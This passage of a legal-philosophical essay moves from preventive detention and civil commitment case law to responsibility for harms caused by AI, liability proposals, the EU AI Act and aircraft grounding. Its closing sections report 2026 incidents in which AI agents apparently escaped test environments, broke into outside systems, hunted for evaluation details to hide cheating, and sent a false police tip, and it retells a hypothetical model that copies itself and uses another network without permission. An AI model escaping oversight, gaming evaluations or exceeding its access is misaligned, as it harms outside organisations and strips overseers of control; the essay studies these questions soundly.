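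Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote White needed, was more cautious. She thought a state might be able to hold a recovered acquittee if it matched the nature and length of the detention to the continuing danger, though it would need some medical justification to hold him as a mental patient. The dissenters thought the crime itself set Foucha apart from other citizens. Justice Clarence Thomas thought the Constitution allowed a state to confine an insanity acquittee until he was no longer dangerous, even after he had become sane.

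*Foucha* shows that a restraint can be unlawful even if nobody intends it as punishment, because a state that proves it is not punishing someone still needs a sufficient reason to confine him.

### Commitment after a prison sentence

Two years later Kansas passed a law much like the one White had warned about. It covered people who had been charged with or convicted of a sexually violent offence and who had a "mental abnormality" or personality disorder that made them likely to commit more. The legislature conceded in the preamble that these people did not have the kind of mental disease that ordinary commitment required. Leroy Hendricks, the first person committed under the law, had sexually abused children repeatedly since the 1950s and had served nearly ten years for his latest offences. He testified that he could not control the urge when he was under stress, and that only his death would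 ensure he never did it again.

In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that Kansas could treat Hendricks as mentally ill and dangerous, and the ninth took no position. The full court divided five to four over whether the law punished him. If it did, Kansas could not apply it to him, because he had committed his crimes ten years before the law existed.

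Thomas, now writing for the majority, noted that Kansas had called the procedure civil and put it in the probate code instead of the criminal code. He said only "the clearest proof" would persuade him to override that description. He found other signs that the law was not punitive. It used past crimes only as evidence of the person's condition, and it did not require proof of a guilty mind. Confinement was unlikely to deter people who could not control themselves. Kansas said they would live much like other committed patients, and it had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt every year that their detention was still justified. The state could confine people even if no treatment existed for them, just as it may quarantine people with an incurable contagious disease.

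Some of these reasons strengthen the state's case when it protects people less. On Thomas' reasoning, a legislature can better show that it is not punishing someone if it lets officials confine him without proving what he intended. The point about deterrence is also awkward for Kansas, which imprisoned Hendricks on the basis that he could have obeyed the law, then confined him on the basis that threats could not influence him.

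Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the majority that confinement and the use of prosecutors and juries did not prove that the law was punitive. He asked whether Kansas had acted as though it wanted to treat Hendricks, whose condition the state insisted was treatable. The Kansas supreme court had called treatment "incidental, at best", and the state had hired nobody to run the programme when it committed him. The majority pointed out that he was the first detainee and that Kansas now claimed to provide about 31 hours of treatment a week. Breyer replied that, if this later evidence was considered at all, the programme's director had testified that Hendricks was receiving essentially no treatment.

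Breyer's strongest argument concerned timing. Kansas said that these offenders needed very long treatment and that prison was a poor place to rehabilitate them, but it did not assess them until their prison sentences were almost over. The delay is easier to explain if the aim was to keep them locked up than if it was to make them safe. Kansas also did not require anyone to consider milder measures, such as a halfway house. Breyer found 17 states with comparable laws, ten of which began treatment soon after a charge. His approach would be less help with an untreatable detainee, and he did not decide what the state would owe such a person.

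Justice Anthony Kennedy, who gave the majority its fifth vote, warned prosecutors not to use the law to make up for a lenient plea bargain. He said that only the criminal courts may seek retribution or try to deter other people, and that he would reconsider if civil confinement came to serve either purpose.

Michael Crane had exposed himself to two women and threatened to rape one of them. The Supreme Court of Kansas overturned his commitment because nobody had proved that he could not control his behaviour. In the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for seven justices that Kansas did not have to prove a total lack of control. It did have to prove serious difficulty in controlling behaviour, enough to distinguish the detainee from an ordinary repeat offender. A diagnosis alone might not establish that difference, since by one estimate 40%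 to 60% of male prisoners had antisocial personality disorder. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected that the majority had not told trial judges how to explain this standard to a jury.

*Crane* stops a state from detaining people who fall in Morse's gap between desert and disease merely because it considers them dangerous. But it requires juries to judge how hard a person finds it to resist an impulse, which is very close to the question Wootton thought nobody could answer.

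### Review without release in Minnesota

Thomas relied heavily on the detainee's right to leave as soon as he was no longer dangerous. Minnesota's programme for sexual offenders shows that people with such a right may still almost never be released. By 2015, after about twenty years, the state had committed more than 700 people, fully discharged none of them, and allowed only three to live outside under supervision. Wisconsin also started its programme in 1994, and by 2015 it had fully discharged 118 people and placed about 135 on supervised release.

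Detainees brought a class action, *Karsjens v. Jesson*, and in June 2015 the federal judge Donovan Frank ruled that the programme was unconstitutional. Minnesota did not regularly assess whether detainees still met the criteria for commitment, so it could not know how many it was holding needlessly. Detainees had to petition for release themselves, through a slow procedure. Frank concluded that the system was punitive in effect. The first person to be fully discharged, in 2016, was a man whose offences dated from his childhood.

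A federal appeals court reversed Frank's ruling in 2017, holding that he had applied too strict a standard. To win, the detainees had to show that the state's conduct shocked the conscience, and the court held that it did not. After more litigation over conditions and treatment, the same court ruled against them again in 2023. By then Minnesota had released more people, though the programme still held hundreds.

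If nobody leaves in twenty years, it is hard to believe that treatment and review are working as the state promised. The lack of discharges does not prove that any particular detainee was harmless. The state may have selected unusually dangerous people, and Wisconsin may have taken greater risks. But a court that asks only whether officials' conduct is shocking can uphold the programme without deciding whether treatment and review work.

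### The German difference from prison

German criminal courts can order preventive detention to follow a prison term. German law has long classed this detention as a measure of correction and prevention, not a penalty. In 1986 a court sentenced a man known as M. to five years in prison for attempted murder and robbery, followed by preventive detention. At that time a first period of preventive detention could last at most ten years. Parliament abolished the limit in 1998 and applied the change to people already in custody, so M. remained locked up after his ten years ended in 2001.

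In *M. v. Germany* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that M.'s preventive detention was a penalty and that Germany had unlawfully increased it after his offence. The court said it had to look beyond Germany's classification and decide for itself. A criminal court had ordered the detention because of a crime, and the detention had no maximum length. M. lived in a separate wing of an ordinary prison, with small privileges such as wearing his own clothes, and received little special help to become less dangerous.

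Germany's Federal Constitutional Court responded in May 2011 by declaring the country's rules on preventive detention unconstitutional. It did not accept that such detention was a punishment under the German constitution, but it required the state to make detention clearly different from prison. Detainees had to live apart from prisoners, in conditions as close to ordinary life as security allowed. They were entitled to intensive individual treatment, legal help and a judicial review at least once a year. Treatment also had to begin during the prison sentence, so that detention might become unnecessary. Breyer had criticised Kansas for not providing this earlier treatment.

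The European Court considered the reformed system in *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018). Daniel Ilnseher had murdered a woman at the age of 19 and served a ten-year sentence. Courts then ordered his detention under a law passed after the murder. He was first held in a prison, which Germany conceded had breached the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2013 the authorities moved him to a new centre on the grounds of Straubing prison, where he had a better room, more freedom of movement and therapy for a serious mental disorder. The Grand Chamber held that his detention there was no longer a penalty.

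Ilnseher was still detained for the same crime, but his detention stopped being a punishment when the state changed how it held him. This is a strange result if retroactive detention is wrong because people should be able to know the consequences of a crime before they commit it. Ilnseher could no more have foreseen confinement in the new centre than in the old prison. The German approach is much better at making detention humane than at making it predictable. The decision in *Ilnseher* also depended on his mental disorder, so the case gives little support for detaining sane people in equally good conditions.

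### An innocent owner's car

The same dispute arises over property. Tina Bennis and her husband owned a car together. Police in Detroit caught him in it with a prostitute, and Michigan took the car as a public nuisance, though she had not known how he was using it. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the state owed her nothing for her share. Rehnquist, writing for the majority, relied on a long line of cases in which owners lost property because someone else had misused it, and said that forfeiture could deter misuse without being a punishment. Stevens, dissenting, thought that taking the car punished her and could not deter someone who had no reason to suspect anything.

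Three years earlier, in *Austin v. United States* (1993), the Court had treated forfeiture as partly punitive. Richard Austin pleaded guilty to possessing cocaine that he meant to sell, and the federal government tried to take his mobile home and his car repair shop. The justices held that the constitutional ban on excessive fines applied, partly because the federal statutes spared innocent owners, which suggested that Congress was concerned with blame. Michigan's law did not spare innocent owners, so by this reasoning it looked less like a punishment even though it was harder on them. Thomas' point in *Hendricks* that the statute required no guilty mind has the same odd effect.

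*Austin* also set a lower threshold than *Hendricks*. Austin had to show only that the forfeiture of his repair shop could not be explained entirely by a non-punitive purpose such as compensating the government, while Hendricks had to produce the clearest proof that the whole scheme was punitive. The two cases involved different parts of the Constitution, which may explain the difference legally. Still, it is easier for a person to show that the state is punishing him by taking his property than by confining him.

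### Which tests look past the label

A court relies on the label when it takes a law's purpose from the preamble or from the code where legislators put it. Judges can also test how the law operates by inferring its purpose from what officials do, as Breyer did from the delay in treatment. Cafaro's release would be evidence of the same kind. Judges are much more likely to catch officials who want to punish people by civil means with the second method, because officials seldom admit to this aim.

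Conditions of detention are harder to disguise because a judge can inspect them, but good conditions show only that the state is not being needlessly harsh. Treatment and review are easy to promise, and the *Hendricks* majority gave Kansas credit for promises it had barely begun to keep. To assess treatment and review in practice, a court would need to know how many hours of therapy detainees receive, how often independent experts examine them, and how many are released. Few releases would not prove that a state was punishing people, but would be a good reason to require the state to explain them.

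Stigma was Feinberg's main concern, but none of the seven factors covers it directly. Stigma does not depend on whether a statute is labelled civil. Kansas labelled its statute civil but called the people detained under it "sexually violent predators", a name that condemns them about as strongly as a conviction could.

Pereboom and Caruso's quarantine would do well on most of these tests, but it would have more difficulty avoiding stigma. Caruso would normally detain competent people only after a crime, so the public would know that nearly everyone detained had committed one, whereas neighbours do not assume that a patient on a tuberculosis ward has hurt anyone.

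## Who is blamed when a machine does harm

When a driverless car breaks a pedestrian's leg, the pedestrian may want someone to blame even if no person involved did anything wrong. The owner can take the car off the road without condemning it, whereas neighbours condemn a detained man because they know he committed a crime.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine does harm and no person seems fairly answerable. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe how people divide responsibility for simpler machines. People hold the driver responsible for a car accident if the car worked as specified, and the manufacturer if the brakes failed because the factory fitted them badly. But a car that learns from data may have no driver, and its manufacturer may have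 been unable to predict what it would do.

The pedestrian hit by the woman who had her first seizure at the wheel similarly had no claim against her. Learning machines could make such cases common, but the difference is that a company has chosen to sell a machine whose behaviour it cannot fully predict.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, the philosopher John Danaher thinks the law can compensate victims fairly easily. Legislators could hold manufacturers strictly liable, make one party pay for harm another causes, as employers do for employees, or set up an insurance fund. Victims would then be paid even though neither the machine nor its maker deserves to suffer.

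Some philosophers deny that there is a gap even in morality. According to *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021), Henrik Sætra argues that people who deploy a system they neither understand nor control are responsible because they chose to deploy it. This is convincing if a company rushes an untested car onto the road, but less so if it tested the car for years and the car kills fewer people than human drivers do.

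### Many people with something to explain

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the usual problem is too many responsible people. He is concerned with answerability, which Duff distinguished from liability, and he thinks it does not require fault. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she helped cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

Kiener's main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. Most philosophers who write about answerability would say that the driver has nothing to answer for, because the accident does not reflect his judgment. Kiener replies that it would be appalling for the driver to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. The driver's duty to protect pedestrians did not end when he failed to protect one, so he should now do the next best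 thing, which includes explaining what happened and assuring the parents that he took their child's safety seriously.

Kiener then imagines a driverless car that crashes in fog. Carol, an engineer, wrote software that speeds up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener thinks both Carol and Dan must answer for the crash, and so must any testers, regulators and designers who contributed to it. Someone whose faulty backup system never switched on does not have to answer for the crash, because that system did not help cause it.

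On this account, the car itself does not have to answer for anything or deserve anything. A dozen people may each tell the victim that they were careful, which has some value, but none of them has to pay her hospital bills or fix the software. Kiener admits that dealing with so many answerable people is hard in practice. A law that made one company answer for all of them would help, and could also make that company pay.

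Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that machines leave responsibility gaps but denies that these gaps threaten anything worth protecting. Like Caruso and Waller, she doubts the value of blaming people because they deserve it. She thinks what matters is whether people behave responsibly and do less harm, and that the main moral questions about AI are how it makes moral decisions and what the people behind it want. A machine that deserves nothing therefore poses no special problem for her. Her argument will not reassure people who believe in desert, but even they could agree that making a car safer matters more than finding someone to blame.

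### What blaming a machine could achieve

The philosopher Christian List sees parallels between artificial agents and corporations, which people hold responsible although they are not human. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, adopt his definition of a minimal agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. List suggests that such a system should have assets or insurance, so that it or its legal representatives can pay fines and compensation. The system can pay a fine this way without deserving it. List also thinks a future system could meet the conditions for moral responsibility, but his scheme for compensating victims does not depend on this.

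Altehenger and Menges ask whether people should also blame such systems. They imagine a self-driving car that puts getting customers home quickly ahead of protecting pedestrians. Blame probably does not harm the car, so it could not give the car what it deserves, and they see nothing good in making the guilty suffer anyway. But blame has other purposes. If engineers built the car to learn from complaints, blame could change how it drives. Even if they didn't, pedestrians who blame the car can protest that their safety matters, start a discussion about how cars ought to behave, and show support for victims. People blame dead slaveholders for similar reasons.

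They also think that blame helps people manage their relationships with machines. If a program that plans a household's staff rota starts doing that job badly because it is searching for bargains, its users may stop relying on it and replace it. A regulator that revokes a ferry company's licence after a fatal accident withdraws its trust in much the same way. But this hardly looks like blame, since replacing an unreliable program is closer to the objective attitude that Strawson contrasted with resentment.

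Altehenger and Menges conclude that people have some reason to blame machines even if the machines are not blameworthy, though other reasons may outweigh it. Blaming a person who does not deserve it is unfair because it hurts her, but they think this objection does not apply to machines. They acknowledge that blaming a car might distract people from a culpable manufacturer. In most cases, pedestrians could protest just as well by blaming the manufacturer, which can also change the car.

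### Ships and algorithmic corporations

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose that an artificial agent should sometimes be a legal person, able to hold rights and duties under the law as corporations do. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so a machine could be subject to sanctions without having the right to vote. They do not claim that the machine is conscious, and their proposal does not require it to deserve anything.

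Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model. Because a ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind several companies, courts allow victims to sue the ship itself. If nobody appears to defend it and pay the claim, a court can order its sale. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, a court could seize its money or stop its software.

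Leibo and colleagues object to the simpler rule that every agent must have a human owner or guardian, because owners die and can conceal themselves, and an owner may say he could not have foreseen what his agent did. For agents with known owners, they suggest adapting a Roman practice. A slave owner could give a slave a separate fund for doing business, and the owner was liable only up to the amount of the fund. Similarly, an AI agent's owner would set aside capital or buy insurance before letting the agent trade.

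The comparison with ships has a weakness, which Leibo and colleagues partly recognise. A ship is in one harbour at a time, and it is worth money to someone. An agent may copy itself and return under a new identity, as the owners of a failed company sometimes start another to escape its debts. Its seized software may also be worthless. Sanctions would therefore work only if someone made it hard for agents to get new identities.

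*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with the problem of identity. In its story, a user accepts an AI model's offer to improve her internet connection. The model makes seventeen copies of itself and consults systems from other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells her that her network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody can say which one broke the law or even how many agents there were.

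One proposal is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. It would act only through a secure digital certificate, and its managing system could authorize other systems to take particular actions in its name. Investigators could then trace every official act to the corporation's human owners, who might be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

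The corporation is also expected to encourage AI systems to obey the law. Whatever an agent is trying to do, it needs money and computing power. If the corporation must pay damages when it harms someone, the systems running it have less to spend on their goals, so they have a reason to be careful and to share control only with systems that have the same goals. Corporations that choose badly should run out of money and close. Over time, the remaining ones should behave like single agents with consistent aims.

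Arbel and colleagues say their argument does not depend on whether the systems are conscious, and it does not rely on desert. A fine works if it stops a system from achieving its goals. But the system must be able to foresee the fine and change its plans, which is a modest form of reasons-responsiveness. The prediction about how these corporations would develop is also untested. Companies run by people sometimes treat fines as a cost of business, and one run by machines could do the same if crime were profitable enough.

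### The retribution gap

A court could order an A-corp to pay the victim's family and still leave them dissatisfied, because people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment. Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. As machines do more of the world's work, they will cause more of its harm, even if each machine is safer than the person it replaced. A machine that lacks the necessary mental states cannot deserve punishment. Its programmers may not deserve it either, because they neither intended the harm nor acted recklessly, and any blame they do deserve may be small and divided among a large team.

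Danaher considers whether people might close the gap by treating machines as culprits, as the hotel owner in the television comedy *Fawlty Towers* does when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Experiments in the 2000s found that people held robots more responsible if the robots were more autonomous or looked more human, and less responsible if the robots explained what they were doing. Danaher worries that companies could use such findings to design robots that draw blame away from the companies.

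Legislators could instead hold senior managers responsible for their machines, as military law holds commanders responsible for their troops. Danaher cites the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general, as a warning. Yamashita was executed for war crimes his soldiers committed in the Philippines, although his communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about them. A rule this severe might also discourage companies from building machines that would save lives, but a less severe one would often leave nobody to punish.

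Danaher expects the gap to lead to scapegoating, because people who want to punish someone may settle for a programmer or manager who does not deserve it. He also expects people to lose trust in the law. Some legal scholars think that people have fairly fixed intuitions about punishment, and that those who see the courts ignore these intuitions may punish offenders themselves. According to Gogoshin, the philosopher Peter Königs replies that sanctions meant only to prevent harm could also satisfy the public. Shariff's experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since participants recommended years in prison for a killer described to them as harmless.

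The third effect is an opportunity for people who oppose retribution. If punishment intuitions come partly from culture, as other scholars think, then repeated harm without a culprit might make the public more willing to consider systems that aim to reduce harm. Caruso thinks every crime already leaves a retribution gap, because people want the offender to suffer and no offender deserves to. A public that learned to respond to dangerous machines with repairs and restrictions might wonder why it treats dangerous people differently. But most people excuse the machine because it lacks something they think a murderer has, so getting used to blameless machines could leave their view of murderers unchanged.

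### Asking people to punish a machine

Lima and colleagues tested whether people want to punish machines. They recruited 3,315 US residents online and repeated the study with a demographically representative sample of 244. Each participant read about a harmful act in medicine or war. The agent was an AI program, a robot or a human, and acted either under human supervision or on its own.

On a scale from 0 to 3, participants in the main study gave machines an average punishment of 1.42, compared with 2.41 for humans. They held machines moderately responsible, at 1.48, but rated the machines' awareness of what they had done at only 0.54. Agents that acted on their own received slightly more punishment than supervised ones.

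The participants also doubted that punishing machines would work. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated punishment at −0.75 as a deterrent and −0.89 as retribution. They were more hopeful that a machine could learn from its mistakes, at 0.55. But those with more hope of this were no keener to punish machines, so a wish to improve the machine does not seem to explain the wish to punish it.

Recommending punishment for a machine in a story has no real consequences, so a rating of 1.42 may express little more than disapproval. Only the participants who judged machines had just answered questions about punishing them, which could have affected the comparison with humans. The results still support Danaher's claim that people can want to punish something they hardly regard as aware.

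The results are less encouraging for List and for Arbel and colleagues. Participants rated the idea of letting machines own assets at −0.96, and a machine without assets cannot pay anyone. Perhaps people would object less to a corporation with human owners, but the study did not test this.

### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computers. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) mention these intrusions among the harms that make it urgent to decide who is liable. Because American courts do not recognise an AI system as a legal person, jurors cannot assign it any fault. The researchers wanted to know what happens to the blame jurors would otherwise assign to it.

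Researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four imaginary cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. Participants first divided the fault between the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

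Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Their answers were at most weakly related to how much they thought everyday AI systems could plan or feel. Like the participants in Lima's study, they did not seem to need to see a mind in the machine to blame it.

One participant assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the author who was the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The participant's second answer gave the AI no share and assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. Although the company had supplied the AI, its share fell by 10 points rather than rising to 55%, as it would have if the company had taken over the AI's share.

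Of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault, 71 (73%) reassigned part of it to the victim or the user when the company could have absorbed it. This figure includes people who merely scaled up everyone else's share to make the total 100%. Without them, the proportion falls to 27%. The higher figure matters more if the law should treat an AI system like an employee, since an employer normally takes on all of an employee's share. The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shifted blame towards the victim or the user. However, the experiment can't rule out that some people simply changed their minds, because it had no group that divided the fault twice without hearing about the AI's legal status.

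Suppose the author in this case lost $100,000 and the user has no money. If the company took on the AI's share of the blame and each party paid only for its own fault, the author would get $55,000. Under the participant's second answer, the author gets $30,000. Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who were careless with AI, which would let the author collect the full amount they owe from either one. The company would then have to pay $75,000, but the author would still be out the $15,000 lost by taking on more of the blame.

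Such a rule might tempt jurors to invent fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. In a third round, the researchers explained this rule or a similar one to some participants and showed them how much money each division of fault would produce. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that changed who had to pay, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned about rules without thresholds. The European Union's new rules, which cover products released from 9 December 2026, treat AI systems as products and make companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable.

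These results are relevant to Danaher's fear of scapegoating, although participants assigned fault for accidents rather than choosing whom to punish. They also complicate Altehenger and Menges' view that blaming a machine is harmless. Blame may not harm the machine, but a victim could be assigned some of the machine's blame and receive less compensation.

### If the machine could be wronged

Altehenger and Menges argue that blame does not harm present and near-future AI systems. They do not claim that these systems lack moral status, which something has if others can wrong it for its own sake. Arbel and colleagues say that the need to give AI systems incentives is one reason to treat them as legal persons, and that consciousness would be another. If a system had interests of its own, seizing its computing power could harm it. A skeptic such as Pereboom would then have to justify the seizure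 without saying that the system deserved it, just as he must for a human offender.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that policy should set aside the question of what machines can feel and try to reduce conflict between people. Kant thought people should treat animals well because cruelty to animals can make people cruel to one another, and something similar may apply to machines. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan named and promoted their bomb-disposal robots and sometimes risked their lives for them, although they knew the robots could not suffer. Leibo and colleagues expect people to disagree bitterly about protecting such machines, and companies to profit by making them seem vulnerable.

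This is a good reason to distrust appearances. But it would also let a company destroy a system that really did suffer, as long as nobody was fond of it. Anyone who thinks that might be wrong needs a way to restrain dangerous systems without first settling whether they have interests.

The principle of least infringement allows no more harm to a dangerous agent than protecting the public requires. Suppose an AI agent has defrauded hundreds of customers, and the company that runs it can either delete it or store it where nobody can run it. If the storage is secure, the public is equally safe either way. Deletion would then do more to the agent than protection requires, which is also Pereboom and Caruso's objection to the death penalty. Storage also lets the company restart the agent if investigators discover that a customer had tricked it, or if scientists later find that such systems have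 interests. A paused program presumably does not experience the wait, so storage may also be much easier on it than prison is on a person.

The principle does not always favour storage. If thieves could copy the stored agent and run it, the company might have to delete it. If the agent would be harmless without access to money or the internet, the company should perhaps keep it running without that access. A pause that nobody ever reconsiders may be little better for the agent than deletion, so a stored agent with interests would have a claim to regular reviews, like those Caruso wants for human detainees, and would need someone to represent it at them. A guardian would be better suited to this than an owner because, as Leibo and colleagues point out, an owner usually has the right to destroy his property, whereas a guardian must act for his ward's benefit.

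The company would also have to decide what to store. An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and many different agents can run on the same model. Leibo and colleagues are concerned with agents that remember past dealings and change because of them. A company that promised to keep the weights of every model it retired but erased these memories might preserve the model and still destroy the agent. If the seventeen copies in Arbel's story were still identical, storing one might be enough, but if each had since learned different things, the company might have to keep all seventeen.

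## Stopping a dangerous machine before anyone is found at fault

Before a company can decide whether to delete or store a dangerous AI agent, someone has to stop it, often without knowing who is to blame. Aviation regulators have grounded aircraft without knowing who was to blame for decades. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea and killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed minutes after take-off and killed 157. China grounded its MAX aircraft the next day, and most other countries soon followed.

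### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American agency that had certified the MAX, said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the plane. The next day it grounded the plane by emergency order. Wreckage from the second crash and better satellite data on the flight path had revealed similarities to the first crash, and the FAA cited the possibility of a shared cause. It did not have to show that Boeing had broken any rule. The airlines that lost the use of their aircraft had done nothing wrong, and nobody took the order as an accusation against them.

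Investigators linked both crashes to software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The FAA ended the MAX's 20-month grounding in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software and the agency had approved new pilot training.

The criminal case took far longer. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two of its pilots had misled FAA officials about the software. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept to the agreement. They charged only one person, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. In 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal,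 and in November 2025 he dismissed the case at the government's request.

The FAA could ground the MAX once it had good reason to think that another aircraft might crash. If it had needed a conviction first, it could never have done so, because prosecutors had to prove what particular people knew and what they meant to conceal.

### Investigators who do not assign blame

Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation, sets rules for investigating accidents. Under the annex, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Courts and prosecutors may still do so, but their proceedings must be separate from the investigation.

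The Indonesian investigators who studied the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors. These included the software's dependence on one sensor, a repair shop's miscalibration of a sensor, and faults that nobody had properly recorded in the aircraft's log. A court awarding damages would need to decide how much each company's failure mattered, but the investigators could recommend correcting all nine factors without doing so.

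Annex 13 also restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements outside the investigation, unless the authorities decide that the need for them outweighs the harm to future investigations. In the United States, nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's final accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Pilots and mechanics have less reason to hide a mistake from investigators if a victim's lawyer cannot rely on the investigators' conclusions.

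### What European officials can withdraw

The European Union's AI Act gives officials similar powers over software. Under Article 79, a national authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether the system complies with the Act. The Act takes its definition of risk from general product law, and that definition concerns the product itself. A product presents a risk if it could do more harm than is reasonable and acceptable in normal or foreseeable use.

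If the system does not comply with the rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can itself ban or withdraw the system. The authority must find a breach, but it does not have to find that anyone intended it or was careless.

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Suppose a company makes software that decides which emergency patients doctors should see first. The company has tested it, documented it and arranged for staff to oversee it, as the Act requires, but in use the software keeps ranking patients with one rare condition too low. An authority can order the company to take "all appropriate measures" to remove the danger. The Act doesn't list these measures, but they might include a warning to hospitals or, if nothing milder would work,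 withdrawal of the software. The authority must also inform the European Commission, which decides whether the order was justified. Like the woman who lost her driving licence after her first seizure, the company can be ordered to stop even though it has obeyed every rule.

Article 93 deals with general-purpose models, on which other companies build their own products. The Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may ask for measures to reduce a risk only if there is a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the Union. Withdrawal has no such condition and need only be "necessary and appropriate". The test is therefore vaguest for the most drastic measure, although general European law would still require the Commission to act proportionately.

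All three articles have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 82 has little to apply to yet, because an amending law in force since July 2026 postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. Officials can already use Articles 79 and 93. But the Act mostly exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, and officials cannot withdraw a system from the market if the company has never sold it. In 2026 some of the worst incidents began inside a company's own research systems.

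### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models left their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face got in touch. About 700 agents took part. A researcher quoted in Keith (2026), in *Panel*, said they were looking for information about how OpenAI was evaluating their performance, because they had been cheating.

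Similar incidents have been reported. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports California's allegation that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. One of the sites was a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a May attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, which independent researchers attributed to OpenAI agents. The article describes reported attempts to hack the US Department of Commerce as well. In October, Anthropic's models also tried to get into government sites, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

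OpenAI told California officials that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

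OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". This ability is a good reason to stop such agents quickly, but the lack of human direction is also the main obstacle to prosecuting anyone for what the agents did.

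### Why the American hacking law fits badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew at the time about the facts that made the access unauthorised. One part of the Act punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they broke into the computer intentionally. As far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face or knew they were doing it.

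At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested taking the reports on the incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result would read like an indictment containing the defendant's confession. The substitution matters because American courts can treat an employee's guilty mind as the company's own if the employee committed the crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Ohm's exercise shows how serious the conduct was, but an AI agent is not an employee, and courts do not recognise it as having a mind whose guilt could pass to the company.

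The lawyer Elimu Kajunju thinks experience can supply the missing knowledge. The first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know its agents might behave this way, but he says nobody can claim that after the second or third. His argument is persuasive about carelessness, because a company that keeps running such tests without better controls knows it is taking a serious risk, which lawyers would usually call recklessness. But knowing that some agent may one day break into some computer is different from knowing about this particular break-in. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not bring a charge under the Act as it stands.

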